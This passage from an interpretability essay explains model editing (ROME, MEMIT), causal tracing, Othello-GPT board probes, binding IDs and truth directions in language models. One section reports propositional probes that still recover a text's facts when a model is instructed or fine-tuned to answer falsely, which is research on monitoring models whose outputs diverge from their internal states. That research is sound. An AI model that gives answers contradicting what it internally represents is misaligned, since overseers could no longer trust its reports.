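This edit puts the tower in Rome and returns the Louvre's value to exactly $(1, 0)$. But it changes the value of a third key, $(0, 1)$, from $(0.5, 0)$ to $(1, -0.5)$, which the first edit didn't do. In two dimensions, an edit can leave only the keys on one line unchanged. A real layer has thousands of dimensions, but ROME estimates $C$ from 100,000 sampled keys and can only keep the changes to their values small on average.

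### What a single edit changed

The researchers tested ROME on CounterFact, a dataset they built from false statements to which the models initially gave low probability. They made 7,500 separate edits at layer 18 of GPT-2 XL. After practically every edit, the model gave the new object a higher probability than the true one. The same was true for 96.4 per cent of paraphrased prompts, although the average difference between the two probabilities fell from 97.9 percentage points on the original wording to 62.7 on paraphrases. To check for spillover, the researchers tested prompts about similar subjects, such as the Louvre after an edit to the Eiffel Tower. The model gave the correct object the higher probability in 75.4 per cent of these prompts, compared with 78.1 per cent before editing.

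Some edits also had consequences that the researchers had not specified. After they edited the models to place Liberty Island in Scotland, GPT-2 XL wrote that the island's surroundings include Loch Lomond, and GPT-J mentioned the castle of Edinburgh. A model that had only learned to produce "Scotland" after one particular prompt would not do this.

The edits did not carry over to reversed statements. Changing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" leaves "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" unchanged, and altering both takes two edits. Chalmers illustrates this failure with the prompt "Rome has a tower called". The failure makes sense if the layer stores keys and values, because the edit changes what the model retrieves under "Eiffel Tower" and adds nothing under "Rome".

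In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues extended the method to many facts at once. Their editor, MEMIT, finds a target activation for each subject and divides the change needed among several layers (layers 3 to 8 of 28 in GPT-J). *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that ROME requires the new association to hold exactly, whereas MEMIT minimises a combined squared error over new and old associations. In the two-dimensional example, giving the Eiffel Tower's old and new values equal weight would produce $(0.5, 0.5)$. In return, MEMIT can process a large batch. After 10,000 simultaneous edits to GPT-J, the new object was more likely than the true one for 98.9 per cent of the edited prompts and 88.6 per cent of paraphrases. Accuracy on neighbouring facts fell from 83.5 to 73.7 per cent. Reversed statements still needed their own edits.

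### From "editable here" to "stored here"

Meng and colleagues took the success of ROME as confirmation that the middle MLPs store the facts. They also tried editing at different layers, and edits carried over to paraphrases best in roughly the layers with the largest effects in tracing. But they compared averages over many facts, which does not show that an individual fact is easiest to edit at the layers where its own tracing effect is largest.

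Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared tracing with editing fact by fact. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly, then used ROME to edit each one at nine layers. Tracing placed many facts outside the usual editing range of layers 4 to 9, including at layers 1 to 3 and 16 to 20. The edits still achieved, on average, at least 96 per cent of the largest possible increase in the new object's probability at every layer they edited except the last.

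If tracing showed where to edit, edits should have worked better at layers with larger tracing effects. At layer 6, the default for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 per cent. Hase and colleagues found much the same with paraphrases, neighbouring facts, another dataset and GPT-2 XL, so the result is probably not just due to nearly every edit succeeding, which would leave tracing little variation to explain. They also made the editing task as similar to tracing as possible by adding noise to the subject and training the model to produce the correct object, but tracing still explained only about 3 per cent more of the variance.

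Hase and colleagues suggest that this is because information builds up gradually across layers, so an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. A successful edit at a layer therefore does not show that the fact is stored there. They conclude that tracing shows which activations carry information about a fact during recall, whereas editing shows where an intervention can change the answer.

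Editing is also weaker evidence than tracing because ROME inserts a vector that gradient descent has optimised to produce a particular answer, whereas tracing restores an activation that the model computed itself. A good enough optimiser may be able to force that answer from many places in the model. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, demonstrated this for truthfulness in general, not individual facts. They used Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads (the parallel units of its attention layers), and selected the 16 from which a probe could best tell truthful answers from untruthful ones. The best possible edit to those heads made the model's answers about as truthful as fine-tuning across all its layers did, but optimised edits to 16 random heads often worked just as well. They also edited 24 heads individually and found five that were each enough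 on their own, though none had high probing accuracy.

So making a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome by editing layer 18 is very weak evidence that layer 18 stored the tower's location. The tracing results are still evidence about what activations carry during recall, but not about where the model stores the fact between prompts.

### The location varies between models and prompts

Later studies have found similar patterns in other models, though not always in the middle layers. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) reproduced the tracing results on Gemma-2-2B and chose layers 3 to 10 of 26 for editing. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found both of Meng's sites, one at the subject and one at the answer, in models that fill in masked words instead of always predicting the next one. *Moir* (2026) traced facts in base and instruction-tuned versions of three model families.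 In Llama-3.1-8B, the most important MLPs were in layers 2 to 8 of 32, with a peak at layer 4. In OLMo2, recall was spread over more layers than in the other two families.

The components that recall facts can also differ between models. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) compared GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek models in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* In the Qwen-based models, attention in the earliest layers contributed more to recall than the MLPs did. Researchers therefore need to check claims about middle-layer MLPs again for each new model.

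Even within one model, the layer that causal tracing identifies can depend on the wording of the prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports tracing three prompts to which the model correctly answered "Paris". Tracing pointed to layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 for "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". The first and third prompts both begin with "The Eiffel Tower", so in the clean runs the model computes the same activations for those words. Unless random noise accounts for the four-layer difference, it must come from the rest of the prompt. Causal tracing measures how an activation contributes to answering a particular prompt, and this can change while the activation stays the same.

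### Negation

CounterFact's tests mostly check whether a model produces the new object when it should, so a model could pass them by learning to say "Rome" whenever the Eiffel Tower comes up. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested edited models on prompts where the new object would be wrong. It applied nine recent editing methods to two post-trained models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In one example, the edit changed Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English. The edited models also confidently answered "English" to "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". All nine methods failed in this way on all four datasets tested.

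Laubrock found that several base models handle negation badly even without editing, so the edits may not be the only cause of the errors. But Liu and colleagues also ran the reverse test. When they edited a model with the statement that Darrieux's mother tongue is *not* English, it answered "English" to the prompt without "not", just as it did after the opposite edit.

The position of the edit helps to explain this. These methods write the new value at "Darrieux", before the model reads "is" or "is not", so the value pushes the output towards "English" in both cases. Later layers would have to use the "not" to counteract it. This is possible, since a model that has recalled "French" at the same position also has to avoid outputting it after "is not". But the editing objective does nothing to preserve that step.

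In another test, the researchers prompted edited models to label sentences such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English" true or false. Every editing method scored much lower on this test than when the model only had to produce the new word. An edit can therefore change the word a model produces without a corresponding change in how it labels the sentence.

Standard tests have also exaggerated how well editing works. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) found that evaluators often gave the model the correct earlier tokens of an answer when testing whether it could produce the next one. Every method performed worse when the model had to generate the whole answer itself.

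### Thousands of successive edits

One edit to one layer causes little measurable damage, but the damage accumulates with repeated edits. In the MEMIT experiments, Meng and colleagues applied ROME to GPT-J one fact at a time. It worked well for 10 edits but deteriorated from 32 onwards. After 10,000 edits, the model assigned a higher probability to the new object than to the true one in about half of the edited prompts, as expected from random guessing.

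The Louvre example suggests that this happens because each edit slightly changes the values of other keys, and the next edit starts from the altered matrix. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), GPT-J did steadily worse on neighbouring facts and forgot facts from earlier edits as the edits accumulated. With MEMIT, the model forgot just over a third as many of those earlier facts as with ROME, but it still declined. According to *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026), repeated updates gradually distort the dominant directions of the weight matrices, on which the model's general abilities depend.

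Repeated edits can also damage a model's general language abilities. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) tracked performance on general language tasks through 20,877 successive edits. With four earlier editors, including MEMIT, performance fell to nearly zero within about 4,000 edits. With the paper's new method, most tasks remained stable to the end, although one declined noticeably. *HiEdit* (2026) reports a similar pattern, in which other methods declined sharply after 5,000 edits while its own held up through 20,000.

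Researchers are starting to understand what makes long sequences of edits stable. *More Edits, More Stable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that the most durable editors all rescale each new update using running statistics from earlier ones, and that performance collapsed immediately without this step. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) found that editors that ignore earlier edits damage a model within a few hundred edits, while editors designed so that successive edits have the same result as one large batch preserved general language understanding after 10,000 edits.

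Collapse after many edits was therefore largely a defect of the early methods. It is poor evidence that models have no stable representations of facts, which matters for Mácha's use of editing failures. But stability is a limited achievement, because a model can keep its general abilities through 20,000 edits even if none of them changes how it completes a sentence after "is not".

### An association or a proposition?

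On their project page, Meng and colleagues distinguish knowing a fact from repeating words by rote, because knowledge generalises across contexts. ROME's edits do more than add a memorised phrase, since they still work when the prompt is paraphrased and can lead the model to mention Loch Lomond when writing about Liberty Island. But this kind of generalisation does not require a proposition. An association between Liberty Island and Scotland, with no information about how the two are related, could also make the model more likely to mention Scottish lakes and castles in a text about the island.

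Other edits look very much like such an association. After an edit changed the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2* to Microsoft, GPT-2 XL wrote that Microsoft had used *Sonic Drift 2* for years as a standard for Microsoft Office. The model seems to have acquired a general connection with Microsoft, strong enough to displace the fact that *Sonic Drift 2* is a game. GPT-J still described it as a game after the same edit.

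An association, like a bare list of concepts, is neither true nor false until something specifies the relation. For example, it is false that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome but true that it is north of Rome. In the tracing experiments, the words that specify the relation usually come after the subject, so the activation at "Tower" that has the striking effect comes before them. The model can combine the subject's attributes with the relation only later in the prompt, where it is harder to distinguish a proposition about the tower from a prediction of the next word.

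The choice of facts also limits what these experiments can show about propositions. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) notes that editing research has concentrated on subject–relation–object facts because they are easy to edit and score, which leaves open whether the same localisation holds for other kinds of learning. For example, "No tower in Rome is taller than the Eiffel Tower" is a proposition, but it has no single subject that a layer could link to an attribute such as a city.

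## Decoding board positions and short stories from activations

A model can learn from its training data that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. But if a prompt introduces an unknown person named Greg who lives in Italy, the weights contain nothing about him, so the model can represent where he lives only in its activations. Researchers have studied such temporary facts in text adventures, board games and very short stories. They know every fact about these small worlds, so they can check what they decode.

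### Chests and beakers

Suppose a text describes a chest that contains only a key, and the next sentence is "You pick up the key". The chest is now empty, although the text doesn't state this. A model that tracks the situation would have to change the proposition contains(chest, key) from true to false.

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, looked for such changes in BART and T5. These transformers have an encoder, which reads the text, and a decoder, which writes a continuation. They probed the encoder's final output, so their results do not concern the middle layers. They fine-tuned the models on transcripts of simple text adventures from the TextWorld platform, and on the Alchemy dataset's instructions for pouring, mixing and draining coloured liquids.

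Their probe received two vectors: the average activation over the words for an object, such as the chest, and the same encoder's representation of a short sentence stating the proposition. In TextWorld, the probe had to classify the proposition as true, false or unknown, because a player may not yet have found out whether a key fits a door.

With T5, the probe classified every proposition correctly for 96.9 per cent of objects and pairs of objects in TextWorld, but always predicting the most common final state scored 81.8 per cent. The gap was wider for whole scenes: the probe got every proposition right in 53.8 per cent of them, compared with 1.8 per cent for the same guess. Alchemy was harder, and the probe recovered the contents of 75.5 per cent of individual beakers, while assuming that nothing had changed since the start scored 62.7 per cent. It recovered the contents of all the beakers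 at once only 14.3 per cent of the time.

To test whether the models used this information, the researchers wrote pairs of texts that began with the same description of the beakers, then drained the first beaker in one text and the second beaker in the other. They encoded both texts and replaced the first text's vectors for the second beaker with those from the other text. The model had read no text corresponding to this mixture, but if each set of vectors represents its own beaker, the mixture should represent both beakers as empty. From it, T5 wrote instructions compatible with two empty beakers 75.4 per cent of the time, compared with 37.9 and 29.1 per cent from the original encodings.

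*Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) disputes the conclusion. It evaluated models on Alchemy by their predictions instead of by probes and got contrary results. It also found that adding the true state of the beakers to the training data improved language modelling, which would be surprising if the models already tracked that state well. Li, Nye and Andreas had left open whether a model's mistaken continuations come from errors in the state it represents. That question matters here because we have little reason to call a representation false if it never causes the model to make mistakes.

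### Othello-GPT

In the board game Othello, a player who places a disc flips all the opposing discs caught in a line between the new disc and another of their own. A disc can therefore change colour many times after it is played, and a list of moves doesn't include these changes.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT model with eight layers on such lists. Its vocabulary consisted of the 60 squares where a player can move, and its only task was to predict the next move. It was never given a board or the rules. The researchers trained one version on about 140,000 championship games, less a fifth that they kept for testing, and another on 20 million games of random legal moves. The version trained on random games proposed an illegal move only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 5.17 per cent for the championship version. Memorised games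 cannot explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02 per cent when the researchers removed every game that opened at square C5 from the training data.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the activation at the latest move. Linear probes misclassified at least 20 per cent of squares, compared with about 27 per cent in an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer did far better. In the model trained on random games, their error rate fell to 1.7 per cent at layer 7 of 8, compared with 26.2 per cent at the same layer of an untrained network. In the championship model, their lowest error rate was 9.4 per cent, at layer 4. The two models had the same architecture, so the best layer for reading the board depended on the training data.

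A probe with a hidden layer can do some computing of its own, so the researchers also tested whether the model used the board. If E6 was white, for example, they used gradient descent to adjust the activation at the latest move until the probe classified E6 as black, and then let the model predict the next move. Changing one layer was not enough. In one case, the next layer changed the square back to its original colour, presumably because attention could still draw on the unaltered activations at earlier moves. So they repeated the adjustment at every layer from 4 to 8.

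After this edit, the model's predictions fitted the altered board. The researchers compared its top predictions with the moves that would be legal there, counting both illegal moves it included and legal moves it missed. Over 1,000 positions, it averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 for its predictions from before the edit. The edit worked just as well on 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, with 0.06 errors instead of 2.59. The model cannot have learned responses to these boards from its training games, so it must be able to combine the states of individual squares.

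*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) explains why the linear probes had failed. The model represents whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, and a linear probe for that property works well. To see why it matters, let $m$ be 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let $t$ be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc's colour is then

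$$c = m \cdot t,$$

where 1 means black and −1 white. If an activation contains $m$ along one direction and $t$ along another, a linear probe can read off either of them, but no weighted sum of $m$ and $t$ has the same sign as their product in all four cases. With the right direction, simple vector arithmetic is enough to change a disc's owner and with it the model's moves.

This result is a reason for caution about the content attributed to a model, as well as about the probing method. "E6 is black" and "E6 belongs to the player about to move" can both be true of the same disc, but once the turn passes to the other player, only one of them is still true. A probe trained on the labels "black" and "white" can therefore succeed and still mislead researchers about what the model represents.

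The board representation is a good candidate for something that can be false. It carries information about the game, the model uses it, and training gave it the function of matching the real board. When the researchers made the model represent a white disc as black, its moves suited the altered board instead of the real one. But the researchers caused that error, and the intervention results do not show whether the championship model's natural mistakes come from a wrong board representation or from a correct one and a poor choice of move.

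Later work suggests that the finding does not depend on one small network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello. They report up to 99 per cent accuracy in recovering the board without supervision, and very similar board features across the models.

### Who lives in Italy?

A network can represent an Othello board without a general way of combining concepts, because the board always has the same 64 squares and the network can give each one its own directions. For a story, it also has to represent which concepts go together. If Greg and Laura exchange countries in "Greg lives in Italy. Laura lives in France.", the same four concepts are active, just as the same concepts are active for "Jerry loves Paul" and "Paul loves Jerry". Researchers call the task of connecting each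 person with the right country the binding problem.

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, propose that models solve it with labels, which they call binding IDs. A model attaches one label to both "Greg" and "Italy" and another to both "Laura" and "France". To answer a question about Greg, it looks for the country with Greg's label. If $e$ is a person, $a$ a country and $k$ the number of the pair, the activations are approximately

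$$x_e = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad x_a = f_A(a) + b_A(k).$$

The vectors $f_E(e)$ and $f_A(a)$ identify the person and the country, and the binding vectors $b_E(k)$ and $b_A(k)$ mark which pair the person and country belong to. The binding vectors do not depend on which person or country is in the pair.

The researchers tested this mainly on a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters. Their texts said, for example, that Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob in the capital city of Thailand, and the model had to name the city where one of them lives. They first replaced the activations for one country with those for a country in another text. The model then gave the new country's capital for the same person, as expected if the activations held both the country and a label that the two texts shared. Swapping the positions of the two countries' activations made little difference, so the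 model was not simply pairing words by position.

To swap only the countries' labels, Feng and Steinhardt averaged the difference between second-country and first-country activations over many texts. The countries cancel out in the average, leaving $b_A(1) - b_A(0)$. They added this vector to the first country's activation and subtracted it from the second's. Before the swap, the model answered 99 to 100 per cent of questions correctly. Afterwards, it gave the original answer at most 3 per cent of the time, as expected if each person now had the other's country. Swapping the people's labels instead had the same effect. Swapping both sets of labels should restore the original pairs, and accuracy returned to between 97 and 99 per cent. Random vectors left the answers almost unchanged.

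Unlike the edits to natural-language descriptions of activations, this experiment keeps the concepts fixed and changes only how they combine, so it is much better evidence for propositional structure. But it also suggests that the proposition is unlikely to be found in a single vector. The activation at "Italy" contains the country and a label, and the activation at "Greg" contains the person and a label. Neither can be true or false by itself, because "Greg lives in Italy" corresponds to a match between the two, which the model has to compare. The interventions replaced or shifted activations at every layer, so they do not show that the match exists at one particular layer.

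The researchers found binding IDs in every sufficiently large LLaMA and Pythia model they examined, but they also found a question-answering task for which a model used a different mechanism. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) describes three mechanisms for longer lists. The positional mechanism retrieves an answer by the place of its group in the text, the lexical one searches for the group that contains the person in the question, and the reflexive one uses a direct pointer to the answer. Across nine models and ten tasks, the positional mechanism became unreliable for groups in the middle of the text, and the models combined it with the other two. Even a single model may therefore use more than one format for "who goes with what".

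### Propositional probes

Once researchers can measure binding, they can read out whole statements. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) did this in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, using Tulu-2-13b, a post-trained version of Llama 2 with 40 layers. Each of their texts gives the country, occupation and favourite food of two people, for a total of six propositions.

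The researchers first built a probe for each name, country, food and occupation on a fixed list by averaging the model's activations for that word at layer 20 and subtracting the average for the whole category. A new activation gets the label whose probe it matches best, or no label if every match is too weak. They chose layer 20 because a gradient-based analysis had shown that the middle layers, at the last token of the relevant word, contributed most to the model's later answers.

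The next step is to measure which activations belong together. Feng and colleagues started from texts such as "John lives in Spain. Mary lives in Singapore." They moved the two people's binding vectors to the midpoint between them and did the same for the countries. This erased the information about who lives where, so the model could only guess between the two countries. They then considered small changes in opposite directions: $p$ for John and $-p$ for Mary, $q$ for Spain and $-q$ for Singapore. Let $F(p, q)$ be the average probability that the model gives to the correct country. With no change, $F$ is 0.5. It rises if $p$ and $q$ give John and Spain matching labels. The matrix of second derivatives,

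$$H = \nabla_p \nabla_q F(p, q) = U S V^{\top},$$

therefore shows which pairs of directions restore the binding. The researchers kept the 50 most important directions out of 5,120 and used them to score how strongly two activations $x_s$ and $x_t$ from layer 15 belong together:

$$d(x_s, x_t) = x_s^{\top} U S^2 U^{\top} x_t.$$

In a text about Greg and Laura, the word probes detect both names and both countries. The last step is a lookup that compares the activation at "Italy" with those at "Greg" and "Laura", chooses the name with the higher score, and outputs LivesIn(Greg, Italy).

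The 50 directions affect the model's answers. When the researchers swapped only this component between two people, the model swapped their countries too. This also worked for a third person, although the researchers had computed the directions from texts about two. When a text continued with "the former likes cheese", the activations for "the former" had the same binding vector as the person it referred to. The binding component therefore tracks reference across sentences, not just which words are close together.

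The model also seems to use the labels for people around layer 15. According to the researchers, when the model processes a question about Bob, it retrieves his label there and finds the country with the matching label around layer 30. The middle layers contain the components of the proposition, but the model doesn't use the match to find an answer until much later.

### When the answers go wrong and the decoded facts do not

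Feng and colleagues built their probes from template sentences, then tested them on the same kinds of facts rewritten as short stories and on Spanish translations of those stories. For comparison, they asked the model about each fact directly. They scored both methods by how often all six propositions were right and by the overlap between the decoded and correct sets, which is the number of propositions in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

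| Text | All six right: probes | All six right: answers | Overlap: probes | Overlap: answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template sentences | 97% | 100% | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Short stories | 55% | 93% | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Spanish translations | 26% | 40% | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Templates after "Always answer the opposite." | 98% | 7% | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| Stories after the same instruction | 55% | 4% | 0.90 | 0.48 |
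| Spanish after the same instruction | 24% | 6% | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Spanish after training to answer wrongly | 9% | 0% | 0.68 | 0.00 |

On ordinary stories, the probes usually recovered most of the facts but often missed at least one. Many of the errors were in identifying individual words. In the Spanish texts, for instance, the food probe found the right pair of foods only 58 per cent of the time. Binding was still essential. When the researchers replaced the 50 directions with random ones, the overlap on template sentences fell from 0.99 to 0.33, as we would expect from a method that finds all six attributes but guesses which person each belongs to. Such a method would get three propositions right and three wrong, giving an overlap of 3/9.

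The instruction to answer the opposite barely affected the probes, but the model rarely got all six facts about a text right. Many of its individual answers were still correct, since four right and two wrong would give an overlap of 4/8, close to the scores in the table. The probe results show that activations can preserve the facts in a text even when the model's answers do not. However, they are weak evidence of a hidden disagreement, because the instruction was to give wrong answers, and anyone who does that on purpose has to work out the right answers first.

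Training the model to answer wrongly is a better test. The researchers fine-tuned it to give false answers to questions about Spanish texts, without any instruction in the prompt to do so. It then answered none of the questions correctly, but the decoded propositions still had an overlap of 0.68 with the truth. The fine-tuning mainly affected how the model used its representations to produce an answer. But the probes also got worse, with the share of perfect results falling from 26 to 9 per cent. Either the model had lost some of the content or its encoding had changed, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

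In a further experiment, the model's representation of the text may have been wrong. Feng and colleagues wrote 400 texts that clearly stated the genders of two people in stereotypically male or female jobs. For example, one text said that a CEO lived in Canada and that the person living in Canada was female. They asked the model for the CEO's gender and separately measured whether the activation at "CEO" had a higher binding score with "male" or "female". Both methods were less accurate when the text contradicted the stereotype, although the binding scores were much less biased than the answers. The researchers infer that gender bias affects both how the model represents the situation and how it answers questions about it.

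If so, this is a misrepresentation that nobody inserted. The text describes the CEO as female, but the activations together pair "CEO" with "male". But a noisy binding score could produce the same result, so we would also want to know whether correcting the binding in just those cases changes the model's answers.

A more basic limitation is that the probing method does not read relations from the activations. It infers them from the category of the attribute, since each category in these texts goes with exactly one relation (countries with LivesIn, foods with LikesToEat). If a story said that Greg had left Italy for good, the word probes could still find "Greg" and "Italy", and the only proposition the method could build from them would be LivesIn(Greg, Italy). "Greg does not live in Italy" raises the same problem. The binding results show that the model connects Greg with Italy, but the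 researchers supply the claim that he lives there.

The score also works less well on more complicated texts. With three people, it did not clearly separate the second from the third, even though swapping their binding components worked. It worked well across long gaps between a name and a country, but failed when one pair was nested inside another. The model's own answers also became less reliable when the facts came in an unusual order, so some of these failures may come from the model rather than the probe.

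### What Anna believes

A story can contain propositions that are false within the story. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) gave models texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The model should complete "Anna thinks the cup is" with "blue" and "In fact the cup is" with "red". The text links both colours to the cup, so besides binding each colour to the cup, the model has to keep Anna's belief separate from the facts.

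The researchers studied Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo-2 models with 7 or 14 billion parameters, since models with 3 billion did not reliably track what a character had seen. They used an optimisation method to search for a few directions in activation space with a particular causal effect. Replacing an activation's component along these directions with the corresponding component from another run should change the model's answer in the way the researchers specified.

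Steele and colleagues first looked for directions that control the colour a model attributes to Anna's belief. Exchanging the component along these directions changed "blue" to the colour in the other text. The same directions also controlled the answer about reality, with 87 to 95 per cent of their original effect in the three main models. They call this component a value slot. It contains a colour but does not determine whether the colour is what Anna believes or what is true. In Qwen2.5-7B, the result held at five layers between a quarter and three-quarters of the way through the network, and for materials as well as colours.

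The separation depends on a different component, which the researchers call a router, at the last token of the question. They copied the router from a donor text about another object in another colour, for example one saying that someone believes a box is green. In every test, the model then gave the believed colour from the original text (blue, in Anna's case) where it would otherwise have given the real one. It never gave the donor's colour, which suggests that the router selects whose perspective to report and doesn't carry the colour itself. Copying a corresponding component from a text about reality changed answers from the believed colour to the real one.

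The components for belief and reality are largely separate. In the main comparisons, using one in place of the other produced at most 20 per cent of the effect. The models also rely on both in ordinary processing. In OLMo-2-7B, removing the belief component reduced accuracy on questions about the character's belief from 96 per cent to zero, and removing the reality component reduced accuracy on questions about the facts from 100 to 2 per cent. Removing random directions had almost no effect.

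In a post-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B, a linear probe could tell with perfect accuracy, in all 28 layers, whether a colour word came from the clause about belief or the clause about reality. That information is therefore present at the word, but the component there that controls the colour in the answer does not distinguish between the two clauses. The probe alone would have suggested a different account of how the model selects its answer.

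The model also uses the same value slot for beliefs that the text never states. In one set of stories, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees Anna but not Ben. The model has to infer that Carol thinks the cup is blue. Changing which painter Carol saw changed Qwen2.5-7B's answer in 99 per cent of cases. In the base models, directions found with inferred beliefs also controlled stated beliefs, and vice versa, with 74 to 97 per cent of their original effect. The stories about Carol contain no phrase such as "believes the cup is blue", so the slot does not simply preserve such a phrase.

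The model attributes these beliefs to a character and need not share them. Within the story, "the cup is blue" is false but "Anna believes the cup is blue" is true, so a model that represents the cup as blue for Anna has made no mistake. The reality component doesn't establish what the model itself believes either. It selects what the story presents as real, which a reader can track without believing there is a cup. Steele and colleagues take no position on whether any of these states meets the philosophical conditions for belief. Their texts come from a small set of templates, and one of their control tests failed in the Qwen models, probably because the donor texts produced slightly unusual activations.

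The value slot is hard to call true or false for the same reason as the activation at "Italy". It contains "blue", but when a question is asked, a component at another position determines whether the model reports a fact about the cup or about Anna. We cannot assign the slot a truth value without knowing how the rest of the network uses it.

### How much depends on a closed vocabulary

The propositional probes recognise 60 names, 16 countries, 41 foods and 14 occupations. They can pair any name with any of the 71 other values, which gives 4,260 possible propositions without a separate probe for each. This is an advantage over the Othello probes, which need a classifier for every square. The binding vectors also work regardless of which names and countries the text contains, which is strong evidence that the model's representations have parts that it can recombine.

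But the probes can only return values from a fixed list. Belgium is not one of the 16 countries, so for a text about someone in Brussels they could only return no country or a wrong one. A longer list would solve that problem, but the probes would still not cover negation, quantifiers or relations between two participants of the same kind, as in "Jerry loves Paul". Feng and colleagues name changes over time and the assignment of participants to roles as future work.

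Decoding changes over time may require a different approach from the one that worked for Othello. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) trained probes on texts in which operations change the contents of several boxes. In Llama-3.1-70B, the probes found no consistent representation of all the boxes in the residual stream at the last token. For a network trained only on Othello, keeping the whole board in the vector at the latest move is useful because every next move depends on it. A general language model can leave facts at the words that introduced them and retrieve only those it needs. Finding a complete world state in one vector of a specialised network is therefore weak evidence about where a general model keeps its propositions.

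Small worlds also make it easier to define a correct representation. In Othello, the moves determine the real board. In the stories, Greg exists only in the text, so the researchers count a decoded proposition as correct if it matches the text. But a prompt can also say something false about the real world. If a model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" and a probe decodes LocatedIn(Eiffel Tower, Rome), the model has represented the sentence accurately, but the proposition is false. The decoded proposition would be the same whether the model accepted the sentence, rejected it or treated it as fiction.

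## Directions that separate true from false statements

When a model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome", it could represent what the sentence says without representing that the sentence is false. To test whether a model also represents falsity, researchers look for a truth direction, meaning a direction in its activations that separates true from false statements on any topic.

### From labelled sentences to a direction

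The method starts with simple statements of known truth value, such as "The city of Bhopal is in India" (true) and "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'" (false). The researcher records the activation at the end of each one, usually at the full stop, in a chosen layer. If $\mu^+$ is the average activation for the true statements and $\mu^-$ the average for the false ones, the difference of class means is

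$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-.$$

Countries and Spanish words appear in both true and false statements, so most of what is specific to them cancels out when the average activation for false statements is subtracted from the average for true ones to get $\theta$. To classify a new statement, the researcher subtracts the overall average from its activation $x$ and takes the dot product of the result with $\theta$. A positive score counts as "true".

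In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained one of the first probes for truth, a small neural network that classified statements as true or false from a language model's activations with high accuracy. Collin Burns and colleagues developed another early probe without labels showing which statements were true. Their method takes pairs of statements with opposite truth values and searches for a direction along which the two statements in each pair are far apart. Without labels, it cannot by itself determine which end of the direction represents truth.

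In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) introduced the difference of class means as a truth probe. To choose where to probe, they gave LLaMA-2 models a prompt that labelled two statements about cities as TRUE or FALSE and ended with an unlabelled one, "The city of Chicago is in Canada." They then patched in single activations from a run in which "Toronto" replaced "Chicago", which makes the last statement true. In LLaMA-2-13B, patching moved the answer towards TRUE at three places: the name of the city, the end of the statement, and the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. An activation at the end of the statement can contain information about the whole statement, so they probed there, at layer 15 of 40. LLaMA-2-70B had the same pattern for statements about cities but not for statements about Spanish translations.

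### Moving a statement along the direction

To test whether the model uses the direction, Marks and Tegmark added $\theta$ to the activations at the end of false statements, scaled so that the average false statement would get the same probe score as the average true one. The model then had to label the statement. Let $D$ be the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE, averaged over many statements, and let $D^*$ be the same quantity after the intervention. The normalised effect is

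$$\frac{D^*_{\text{false}} - D_{\text{false}}}{D_{\text{true}} - D_{\text{false}}}.$$

If $D$ is −0.6 for false statements and 0.6 for true ones, and the intervention raises $D$ for false statements to 0.42, the effect is (0.42 + 0.6)/(0.6 + 0.6) = 0.85. An effect of 1 would mean that the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it does true ones.

In LLaMA-2-13B, the effect was 0.85 when the researchers pushed false statements toward true and 0.97 when they pushed true statements toward false. They had computed the direction from statements about cities and tested it on statements about Spanish translations, so it can't have been specific to geography. Logistic regression, a standard way to train a linear probe, found directions that classified the translation statements about equally well but had effects of only 0.33 and 0.52. It fits the boundary that best separates the two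 classes, and other features can tilt that boundary away from the direction the model uses.

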